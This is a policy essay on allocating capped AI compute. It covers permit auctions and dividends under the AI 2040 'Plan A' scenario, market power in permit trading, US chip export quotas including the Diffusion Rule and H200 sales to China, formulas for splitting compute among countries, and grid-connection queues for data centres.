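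Many teams moved, which reduced both shortages and surpluses. Others paid large premiums to stay where they were, because changing their software to run elsewhere would have taken too much engineering time. A regulator can't learn from a table of past use how hard it would be for each user to move. But these were preliminary results from one company, Google, which could have overruled the market at any time.

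In both markets, the owner of the computers also handed out the money. Harvard could help a project by giving it more yen, but a permit regulator can't decide how many dollars A and D have. To help D, the regulator has to give it permits, lend it money or reserve part of the auction for newcomers.

### Compute markets today

Private negotiation makes it hard to shop around for compute. Salmon describes an executive phoning Amazon or CoreWeave to ask for a price. Some spot markets and brokers exist, but Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reports that buyers can end up with capacity that lacks the storage or network they need. Some buyers have lost chips to a higher bidder after signing a contract.

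In 2025, OneChronos, which builds electronic exchanges, and Auctionomics, Nobel Prize winner Paul Milgrom's company, announced a combinatorial market for compute. Much of the case for it in Salmon's essay comes from the two companies' own executives, who argue that buyers would take less risk if they could resell compute they didn't need.

Financial firms are also developing futures, contracts that set a price now for chip time in a later month. A startup planning a training run could use them to protect itself against a rise in rental prices. AI Fire's *Wall Street is turning AI compute into a tradable asset* reports that the exchange operators CME and ICE are preparing contracts for GPU rental and that the Shanghai Futures Exchange is designing a market in AI tokens. In May 2026, speculators on the betting site Kalshi gave a 40% chance that B200 chips would rent for at least $5.91 an hour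 that Friday, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*.

Chip time is less uniform than oil. AI Fire gives a range of $1.40 to $4.27 an hour for the same H100, and BCG's *Understanding the new economics of AI compute markets* lists differences in hardware, timing and location as obstacles to standard contracts. None of these markets trades permission to compute. Under a cap, D would need both chips and permits, and a futures contract on chip rents wouldn't protect it from a jump in the permit price.

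### Plan A's permits and dividend

The most ambitious plan for selling compute permits is Plan A in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while data centres and robots multiply at a limited rate. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* calls the system cap-and-trade, so companies could presumably resell the permits they bought.

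The scenario limits growth in the production of robots and compute to a factor of four each year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, instead write that countries cap growth at one doubling a year. They probably mean the whole economy, which grows by about 85% in 2032–33 in the scenario. The difference matters to anyone copying the plan, because over three years fourfold annual growth multiplies capacity by 64 rather than the 8 that annual doubling would give.

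Under the plan, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The government pays most of the permit fees to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the dividend at $45,000 per person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The podcast Buying Into the Singularity, which interviewed two of the plan's authors, describes these as yearly payments.

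The plan's figures for 2032 are roughly consistent. Paying the dividend to about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion. If the robot cap had quadrupled that year, 60 million of the permits would be new, and at $200,000 each they would also bring in $12 trillion. Fees for compute permits could then cover the plan's payments to people abroad, which start at $1,200 a year for each of about 4 billion adults, or nearly $5 trillion in total.

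The later figures are much harder to believe. The dividend rises 22-fold from 2032 to 2035. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow 8-fold over that period, so the dividend's share of it would have to almost triple. Windfall Trust says the model behind the plan assumes away most economic frictions. If companies adopted AI more slowly, they would bid less for permits and the dividend would shrink. The AI Futures Project itself gives Plan A or something like it only a 5 to 20% chance.

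Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objects that under Plan A an elite would cap compute and robots and create "state-administered scarcity rents". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the US government can already look inside data centres and block a company's products, and that publishing all AI research would spread power more widely. This answers the worry about secret control better than the worry about money, because once the state and its citizens depend on permit fees, they have a financial interest in keeping the cap.

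Voters' interest in auction revenue could lead them to favor a cap that is too tight or too loose. If 100 permits would sell for $1 million each and 75 would sell for $1.5 million each, cutting the number to 75 would raise revenue from $100 million to $112.5 million, so voters would gain from a tighter cap than safety requires. If the 75 permits would sell for only $1.2 million each, revenue would fall to $90 million, and voters would have a reason to resist tightening the cap even when safety required it. A separate body should therefore set the cap, and its budget should not depend on the auction.

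### A share of compute for every citizen

A government could instead give the permits to citizens and let companies buy from them. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested a similar idea, which he called universal basic compute. Each person would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, offer a reason to share compute and not only tax wages or software. In their model, production needs physical capital K, which includes chips and robots, and instructions S, which come from people or AI:

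Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below zero

A negative θ means that machines and instructions cannot easily replace each other. For example, with α = 0.5 and θ = −1, the owners of machines receive S/(K + S) of income. This share is half when K and S are equal, and 90% if AI makes instructions nine times as plentiful as machines. Growiec and colleagues expect it to rise towards 100% once AI can do every essential task, so they favour policies that spread the income from physical capital widely. Both a permit dividend and a citizen's share of compute would do that.

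The need would be greatest if ownership stayed as concentrated as it is now. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything.

At a given price, citizens get the same money whether they receive permits to sell or a share of the proceeds from an auction. If a million adults share 100 permits and the price is $1 million, each has a ten-thousandth of a permit, worth $100 a year. An auction would also pay each of them $100. Because permits can be traded after they are first allocated, the same companies might end up with the compute either way.

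The main difference from a dividend is that people could cancel their shares or sell them in advance. If a tenth of people cancelled their shares, the cap would fall from 100 units to 90, so ordinary people would have some direct influence over the pace of AI. But a person who needed cash could sell all future years at once. With a discount rate of 10%, the share would fetch about $1,000 today, and the seller would regret it if permit prices rose as steeply as Plan A predicts. Letting people sell only one year at a time would prevent this. Companies would also need brokers to buy from a million sellers, and a few large brokers might take much of the gain. For most people, the dividend would be simpler and safer.

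### When one company can move the price

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) works out how far trade can correct a bad first allocation when one large company can move the price and the others take it as given. If the large company starts with more permits than it would use in a competitive market, it sells too few, to keep the price up, and if it starts with fewer, it buys too few, to keep the price down. The market reaches the best result only when the company starts with exactly the number it would use in a competitive market.

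In the running example, suppose A's x-th unit is worth 3 − x/20 to it, in millions of dollars, and the other companies together value their y-th unit at 4 − y/20. With 100 permits, the best division gives A 40 and the others 60, because the last unit is then worth $1 million to both. If A receives a permits, it will choose to use:

x = 40 + (a − 40)/3

A thus keeps a third of any excess and makes up only two-thirds of any shortage.

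| A's first allocation | Units A uses | Permit price | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7 | $0.33 million | $8.9 million |
| 10 | 30 | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| 40 | 40 | $1 million | None |
| 50 | 43.3 | $1.17 million | $0.6 million |
| 70 | 50 | $1.5 million | $5 million |

The loss is small when A starts with 50 permits, but it grows with the square of the error. Auctioning all permits corresponds to a first allocation of zero, and in this example it wastes more than grandfathering does. Schwartz's argument that auctions avoid the risk of market power seems true only of sellers' market power. A minimum price near $1 million would remove A's gain from holding back, if the regulator could estimate the right figure.

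The large company in Hahn's model cares only about the cost of its permits. Misiolek and Elder (1989) added a company that also wants to hurt its competitors. Such a company may buy permits it doesn't need. Suppose D would earn $20 million from 16 permits, and A would lose $30 million in profit if D trained a competitive model. A would then outbid D for all 16 permits, even if it had to leave them unused.

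AI is more exposed to this than most carbon markets, where thousands of factories and power stations buy the same permit. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they all compete with each other.

### What the concentration index shows

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. With shares of 50, 30, 20 and 0:

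50² + 30² + 20² + 0² = 3,800

After the change to 35, 25, 20 and 20:

35² + 25² + 20² + 20² = 2,650

With four companies, the index can't fall below 2,500, its value when each has 25%. The new division therefore achieves 1,150 points of the possible 1,300-point reduction. But the American merger guidelines of 2023 treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and even five equal companies would score 2,000. A regulator would need at least six companies to get below 1,800.

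The index also depends on which companies are counted as one. If A controlled D, their combined share would be 55%, and the index would be 55² + 25² + 20² = 4,050, higher than before the reform.

### Holding limits, idle permits and bans on resale

A holding limit like the Faroese one doesn't guarantee that newcomers get anything. With a limit of 35%, A would have to sell 15 permits, but B and C could buy them all. That could leave shares of 35, 35 and 30, with nothing for D, and the index would fall only to 3,350. A limit of 25% would force equal shares on all four companies, and none could then grow, however well it did. A limit of 35 to 40% with a reserve for newcomers seems better than a very strict limit alone.

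Fisheries can set much stricter limits because a small boat can fish profitably. In Alaska's halibut and sablefish fisheries, most holders can have no more than about 0.5 to 1.5% of an area's quota. Tradable quotas lowered costs there and raised the wholesale price of fish, according to Schwartz, but small fishers and communities suffered the worst of the layoffs. The limits kept any one company from dominating the fishery, but much of the fleet disappeared. A 1% limit wouldn't work for AI, because a company at the limit couldn't train a frontier model.

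Iceland limits a company and its related companies to 12% of the total value of fishing quota. Its law long treated companies as related only when one owned a majority of the other, so a large minority stake didn't count. An AI regulator's ownership test should also cover permits that a company leases and permits that a financial firm holds on its behalf.

A use-it-or-lose-it rule is meant to stop hoarding. Airlines in Europe normally have to use a series of airport slots at least 80% of the time to keep it for the next year. The EU suspended this requirement during the pandemic, then brought it back at a lower level. Even at that level, the Lufthansa group said it would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights in the winter of 2021–22 to protect its slots.

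Faking the use of a chip is much cheaper than flying an empty plane. A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner could rent it out for more than $12,000 a year, even at the lowest H100 price AI Fire gives. A company willing to give up that rent to keep a competitor out is unlikely to be deterred by another $1,000. The rule would therefore need auditors who could tell useful work from pointless work, and it would reward companies for running chips that a supporter of pacing would rather see switched off. It might still catch permits for which the holder has no chips.

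Bans on resale keep out people who want permits only as an investment. Schwartz reports that small red snapper fishers in the Gulf of Mexico resent a "new class of 'sea lords'" who own quota and lease it out. Alaska requires most people who buy halibut quota to be on board when the boat fishes, but lets many of the original recipients, who got their quota free, hire a skipper instead.

A general ban would also stop good trades, including the one that gained A and D $700,000. A temporary ban on selling permits from the entrants' reserve does less damage because it covers few permits. Bans on sales between large companies make more sense when the sale would increase concentration. In 2011 the US aviation regulator let Delta and US Airways swap slots only if some were auctioned to small and new carriers.

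The regulator can deal with A's refusal to sell to D more directly by making every large holder put some of its permits into an annual auction. The EPA did this on a small scale in the American sulphur dioxide market. It held back 2.8% of the permits each year, auctioned them and returned the money to the companies that would otherwise have received them. If A had to offer 10 of its 50 permits each year, it would get the market price for them but couldn't choose the buyer. The regulator would also have to stop A from bidding, because A could otherwise buy back its own permits at any price, since it would be paying itself.

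## Dividing capacity among countries

No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, as one does over companies A, B, C and D. A division among countries therefore has to come either from an agreement or from a country that controls the supply of chips and rations them to everyone else. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the United States has been able to try rationing.

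### The Diffusion Rule's quotas

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is the most detailed compute quota that any government has written. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in the last week of the Biden presidency. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country.

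The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan; CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) gives the full list. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use in any of them without a quota. The bottom tier consisted of China, Russia and other places under an American arms embargo, and exporters could expect a refusal. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier and had quotas.

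The bureau measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it has a TPP of about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100-equivalents

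A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the US government, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. Small orders didn't count towards the cap and needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* set the limit for these orders at 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Companies could avoid the country cap by accepting strict security conditions. A company from a top-tier country could apply for a universal authorisation, which let it build data centres in many countries without separate licences. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside it. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for a national authorisation, which covered one country at a time.

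| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 per buyer per year |
| Country cap | 50,000 over three years |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 100,000 over three years |
| National authorisation | 320,000 per company by the end of 2027 |
| Universal authorisation | 7% of the company's own AI compute |

These routes favoured large companies. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could place 140,000 of them in a single country, nearly three times what all ordinary buyers there could import in three years. The small-order exemption had the same weakness as Europe's exemption for F-gas importers, because small exempt imports could add up to a large total. Thirty buyers could each import 1,700 chips in a year, for a total of 51,000, more than the country's three-year cap.

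The cap was also the same for every country, whatever its size. Estonia, with 1.4 million people, could import as many chips as India, which has about 1,000 times as many people. The cap of 50,000 chips is less than a quarter of the number in Colossus 1, so a middle-tier country without an authorised company could hardly have hosted a frontier developer.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but the bureau gave exporters until 15 May to comply and delayed some of the security conditions for authorised companies until January 2026. Chips already on a ship or plane on 15 May could continue on the old terms if they arrived by 16 June. Under general American export rules, a licence remains valid until it expires unless the bureau suspends or revokes it, so buyers wouldn't automatically have lost earlier licences. The four-month delay gave buyers who had never needed a licence time to stock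 up.

### Why the United States withdrew it

The bureau mainly argued that a ban on sales to China doesn't work if Chinese companies can buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. It cited public reports that they had done so, and it saw some risk of theft or diversion even in allied countries. It also wanted vetted foreign companies to have large numbers of chips, because they might find useful applications that American firms would miss. A quota serves both aims better than a ban does. The larger limits also gave companies and governments a reason to improve security.

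The strongest objections concerned the tiers. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods move freely within the EU's single market. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, argued the rule would push buyers towards foreign competitors. In May 2025 the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, said the rule would have stifled American innovation and hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

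The department announced the withdrawal three days before exporters had to comply. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal came only in November 2026. The quotas therefore never restricted anyone, so nobody knows whether 50,000 chips would have been too many or too few, or how many shell companies would have placed small orders.

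Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) correctly predicted that the concerns behind the rule would also motivate Trump's officials, but the new administration tried other ways to address them.

### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. For chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, the bureau now judges each application separately instead of presuming it will refuse. These limits exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

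The rule caps an exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States. If American customers have received 800,000 H200s, Chinese customers may receive up to 400,000. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay any American order, so in a severe shortage it might have to stop exporting long before reaching 50%. An independent American laboratory has to test samples of every shipment, and the buyer has to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely.

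The bureau licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first deliveries followed in August. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

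China limited imports more tightly than the United States limited exports. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but by November several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each, a tenth of the reported maximum. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government wanted companies to use domestic chips and withheld permission for large imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites these figures from Reuters, which relied partly on unnamed sources.

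Nvidia's accounts show sales revenue but not the number of chips sold. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this may include products other than the H200. That figure also can't cover all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because the price would then be only $4,000 per chip, far less than an H200 sells for.

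On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University as saying that China had largely refused delivery before then. The flow of chips therefore depended on the lower of two limits, one American and one Chinese. A supplier's quota sets only a maximum, and a country that wants its own chip industry may buy less.

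### A fixed quantity or a ratio

The H200 rule limits chips to a fixed ratio of American purchases, so its limit rises as those purchases grow. Even if it starts at the same number of chips as the fixed limit in the Diffusion Rule, it can quickly become much larger.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute, China has 10, and American compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. The United States then adds 120 units in the first year. A 50% ratio lets China import 60 units that year, so suppose the alternative is a fixed quota of 60 units a year. For simplicity, assume China makes no chips and neither country retires any.

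| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US compute | 100 | 220 | 484 | 1,065 |
| China, fixed quota | 10 | 70 | 130 | 190 |
| US lead, fixed quota | 10 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| China, 50% ratio | 10 | 70 | 202 | 492 |
| US lead, 50% ratio | 10 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

A ratio of 50% keeps the United States ahead but cuts its lead from 10 to 1 to almost 2 to 1 in three years. Keeping the original lead would require a ratio of 10%. The fixed quota also narrows the lead at first, but the lead widens again as American purchases grow. A government that wanted to stay ahead would therefore prefer the fixed quota if it expected fast growth and the ratio if it expected a slump. If American purchases fell to 60 units a year, the ratio would allow China only 30, but the fixed quota would still allow 60.

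The H200 rule is much tighter than the table because it applies to one product at a time. American companies can also buy Blackwell and Rubin chips, which don't count towards the Chinese quota. The limit is apparently half of all H200s American customers have ever received, so China could keep importing H200s after Americans move on to newer chips.

A ratio also rewards the exporter for selling more at home, much as Bornstein and Bedi's formula rewards companies for computing more. Suppose Nvidia made a profit of $10,000 on each extra H200 sold in China. Two more American sales would permit one more Chinese sale, so each American sale would be worth an extra $5,000 to Nvidia. Nvidia could discount H200s for American customers to earn the right to export more. A fixed quota gives no such incentive, but officials have to revise it often or it soon becomes irrelevant.

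### From quotas to licences by destination

In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Larger purchases would have faced stricter review. 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, a secondary account, gives the lowest tier as shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

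Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) describes a draft plan that would have required even close allies to invest in American data centres if they wanted to make very large purchases. This would have made the quota more like a sale, with access granted in exchange for investment. The US withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, and an official called the discussions preliminary. Tiers based on order size would have avoided ranking countries, but they would have given buyers a reason to split large orders.

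The rule in force since 19 November has no country caps. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies. In the first five countries, buyers headquartered in the United States need no licence, but the shipments must be reported. An American cloud company can therefore stock a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

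Everywhere else, the main question is who uses the chips. The threshold of roughly 760 H100-equivalents for Chinese customers applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If Chinese customers rented 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites, they would have 14,000 in total, with each site below the threshold. Chips scattered this way would be awkward for training a large model but adequate for inference.

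The rule also applies to chips already abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. That is a very short phase-out for a business with five-year leases.

The bureau's legal position is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. Its support for the bill suggests that it doubted whether it already had that power. The bureau now claims that supplying chips for such rentals has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company that relied on the old advice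 has a fair complaint about that claim, but a much weaker one about a prohibition that applies only from now on.

### Plan A and the missing point of agreement

A supplier can ration chips only while buyers have no good alternative. If China makes enough of its own chips, any limit on its compute will need its consent. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, assumes that the United States and China would agree to jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the planners think China would accept because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

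A limit on growth alone wouldn't give the United States and China equal capacity. Plan A lets production of compute and robots quadruple each year. If the United States starts with 100 units and China with 10, and both quadruple their totals each year for three years, they will have 6,400 and 640, which is still a ratio of 10 to 1. A common growth rate is therefore a form of grandfathering, and China would probably ask for better terms.

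One objection to Plan A is that the United States and China have no obvious point of agreement on robots. Negotiators often settle on a solution that stands out, such as an even split or an existing border, because each side expects the other to accept it. Neither of the obvious rules for capping robots has this advantage. The United States would reject a cap based on the number of robots each country already has, because China has far more. A cap per person would reduce China's lead, so China has reason to resist it. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot, and the bargaining could delay the whole plan.

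In compute, the interests are reversed. The United States would want shares based on present holdings, and China would want shares based on population. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States leads China by 10 to 1 in compute and China leads by 5 to 1 in robots. With about 340 million Americans and 1.41 billion Chinese, three simple rules give these results:

| Rule | US share of compute | US share of robots |
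|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 91% | 17% |
| Population | 19% | 19% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |

The choice between present holdings and population makes a large difference for compute but little for robots, since the United States gets less than a fifth of robots either way. This suggests a bargain in which the United States keeps its lead in compute and China keeps its lead in robots. But the two countries would have to negotiate both caps together, and it would be simpler to settle compute first and add robots a year or two later. China would also have to believe that a lead in robots was worth as much as a lead in compute, which is doubtful if compute is what leads to superintelligence.

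In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic argued that Plan A lacks a procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, an American and a Chinese leader bargain and threaten each other over a risky training method until both ban it. The critic did not expect either country to expose its economy to the other's power without better rules, and doubted that China would accept the need for such an intrusive deal. China already leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity production, and its AI models are perhaps eight months behind.

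The AI Futures Project replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none, and that the country that is falling behind has more reason to want one. This is reasonable, but both countries have to agree about which one is falling behind. If China expects to narrow the American lead from 10:1 to 3:1 without a deal, it expects to have a quarter of the two countries' combined compute. An offer to freeze its share at 9% would then look like a loss.

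Each side also has to consider what it would hold if the deal failed. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's own analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years at about 48%, equivalent to about 6% a year. Any compute that the United States had allowed China to build would remain after a collapse, so American negotiators would be reluctant to give up much of their lead early.

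### Blending present holdings and population

Climate researchers have worked on a similar dispute for decades. *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions* (Raupach et al., 2014) divides the world's remaining carbon budget with the same blend that could move permits from A to D. The old share is a country's share of present emissions, and the new one is its share of population, so when the weight w is 1, everyone gets the same amount. For compute, present holdings replace emissions. The following table is only an illustration, because it assumes a lead of 10 to 1 and the formula covers only two countries.

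| w | US share | China's share | Total cap at which the US keeps its 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 9% | 110 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 27% | 137 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 181 |
| 1 | 19% | 81% | 515 |

An equal split corresponds to a w of about 0.57. The formula turns an argument about principles into a choice of one number, which negotiators may find easier, but it doesn't determine which value is fair.

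The last column shows how growth could help. If the total stayed at 110 units and w were 0.25, the United States would have to shut down or hand over about 20 of its 100 units. If the total rose to 137, it wouldn't have to give up any. Under Plan A's limit, the total could reach 440 units after a year, enough to move to a w of 0.5 while American compute more than doubled.

China would then be entitled to 197 units, almost 20 times what it had, and could hardly make that many chips in a year. Its entitlement would be worth little unless the United States also licensed chip exports to China or let American companies rent part of it from China. An agreement on shares would therefore have to change export controls too.

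The shares can also shift gradually. Under contraction and convergence, which the Global Commons Institute in London has promoted since the 1990s, total emissions fall while each country's emissions per person move to the same level by an agreed date. In the formula, w rises from 0 to 1 over that period. Governments have never adopted this as the rule for a climate treaty, and under the 2015 Paris Agreement each country sets its own target.

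Population is a better guide for dividing inference compute than training compute. Serving twice as many people takes roughly twice as much inference, so a share per person makes sense. But a country with four times the population doesn't need to train a model four times as large, because one model can serve any number of people.

Negotiators could therefore apply the blend to inference and set the same ceiling on training for everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement with a common training ceiling, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research but preserve access to current, safe applications. Countries would not need to divide a total if the same ceiling applied to each training run, but it would constrain the leading country most.

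Adding other countries changes the shares. Suppose India joins with 1 unit of compute and 1.45 billion people, and w is 0.25. The American share falls from 73% to 70%, China's falls from 27% to 18%, and India gets 12%. Most of India's share comes from China's because China's claim under this formula rests mainly on its population. China might therefore prefer to negotiate with the United States alone, even though a two-country agreement would leave out most of the world's people.

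Countries would also have to agree whether rented compute counts toward the country that hosts the chips or the country that uses them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad. If compute counted toward the host, China's present 10 units would shrink to 8, and the other 2 would count toward countries such as Malaysia. If it counted toward the user, governments would need access to the rental records of foreign data centres.

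### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, beginning with the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. It is the most successful example of countries dividing a shrinking supply of an industrial product, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

The Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay its obligations by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and certain related chemicals per person a year. Industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production and consumption by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Industrial countries also pay into a fund that covers part of developing countries' cost of switching to other chemicals.

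The two groups also measured their CFC cuts from different baselines. Industrial countries used their 1986 levels, while developing countries used the lower of their average consumption from 1995 to 1997 and 0.3 kilograms per person. The later baseline let developing countries count their industries' growth since 1986, and the 0.3-kilogram ceiling limited what a country could gain by inflating its figures.

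When governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2016, some of the baseline years they chose were still in the future. The years were 2011 to 2013 for industrial countries, 2020 to 2022 for China and most developing countries, and 2024 to 2026 for India and some other hot countries. Each country's baseline combined its average HFC use in those years with part of an earlier allowance for a related group of chemicals.

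For compute, a ten-year grace period would be far too long. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a country's compute would grow more than 2,600-fold in ten years. If the leading country froze its compute, a country with a hundredth as much would overtake it in less than six years at that rate. A test based on compute per person would also exempt the wrong countries. In the example, the United States has about 41 times as much compute per person as China, so China could qualify for a grace period even though it has the second-largest total. A limit on a country's total compute would be a safer test, and would still let most of the world increase its compute.

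The treaty sets separate limits on production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. That distinction would matter even more for chips, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but runs few of them. Taiwan would have by far the largest share if compute rights were allocated by production, and the United States would if they were allocated by use. An agreement could limit both production and use, with factory inspections to check how many chips exist and data-centre inspections to check where they are.

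Countries may also transfer production rights to each other. If one may produce 100 tonnes and another 50, the first can transfer 20 tonnes, leaving them with limits of 80 and 70. Their combined limit stays the same, and both must notify the treaty's secretariat. Governments included this rule partly so that companies could close small, inefficient plants and concentrate production elsewhere. Small allied countries could do something similar with compute, for example by pooling their shares in one large data centre where electricity is cheap. The United States and China would be much less likely to transfer shares to each other, for the same reason that A won't sell to D.

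The comparison with CFCs is weakest on the purpose of the limits. CFC limits fall to near zero for every country, so a grace period gives only a temporary advantage, whereas shares under a compute cap would matter for as long as the cap was in force. Companies also had substitutes for CFCs, and using more CFCs did not make a country more powerful. The treaty's bans on trade with non-members would be easier to copy. If members sold advanced chips only to one another, a country outside the agreement would have a strong reason to join, at least until it could make such chips itself.

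## Changing the rules for data-centre sites and grid connections

A company with chips and permits still needs a site with a grid connection. Grid operators and governments decide where and when large data centres may connect, and in 2025 and 2026 some of them moved hundreds of existing applicants to new rules. Although they were rationing electricity rather than AI, they had to decide which applicants would keep their places.

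### How a place in the queue becomes a right to run compute

A developer who wants to connect a large data centre applies to the grid company, which studies whether its lines can carry the extra demand. If they can, the developer signs an agreement for a set number of megawatts from a set date. At Colossus 1's 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 100-megawatt connection can run about 71,000 chips. The grid company has to hold the agreed capacity for the developer, even if the developer never builds anything.

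A place is therefore valuable long before construction starts. Cottrell, a lawyer quoted in New Project Media's *Seyfarth partner dissects ERCOT’s Batch Zero proposal’s importance for near-term projects*, says that an early allocation of capacity can be a major advantage in raising money and signing up customers.

A place in the queue for a grid connection used to cost very little. National Law Review's *The New Race for Power* compares a place in the British queue to a free call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. In Texas, Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, set a study fee of at least $100,000, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. If a 500-megawatt connection would be worth $50 million to a developer, paying a $100,000 fee makes sense even with a 1% chance of building.

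The developer can also apply at five sites and build at one, so the grid company receives requests for 2,500 megawatts instead of 500. When the grid company handles requests in order of arrival, a long queue gives developers a reason to apply before they have a customer or a design, which makes the queue longer.

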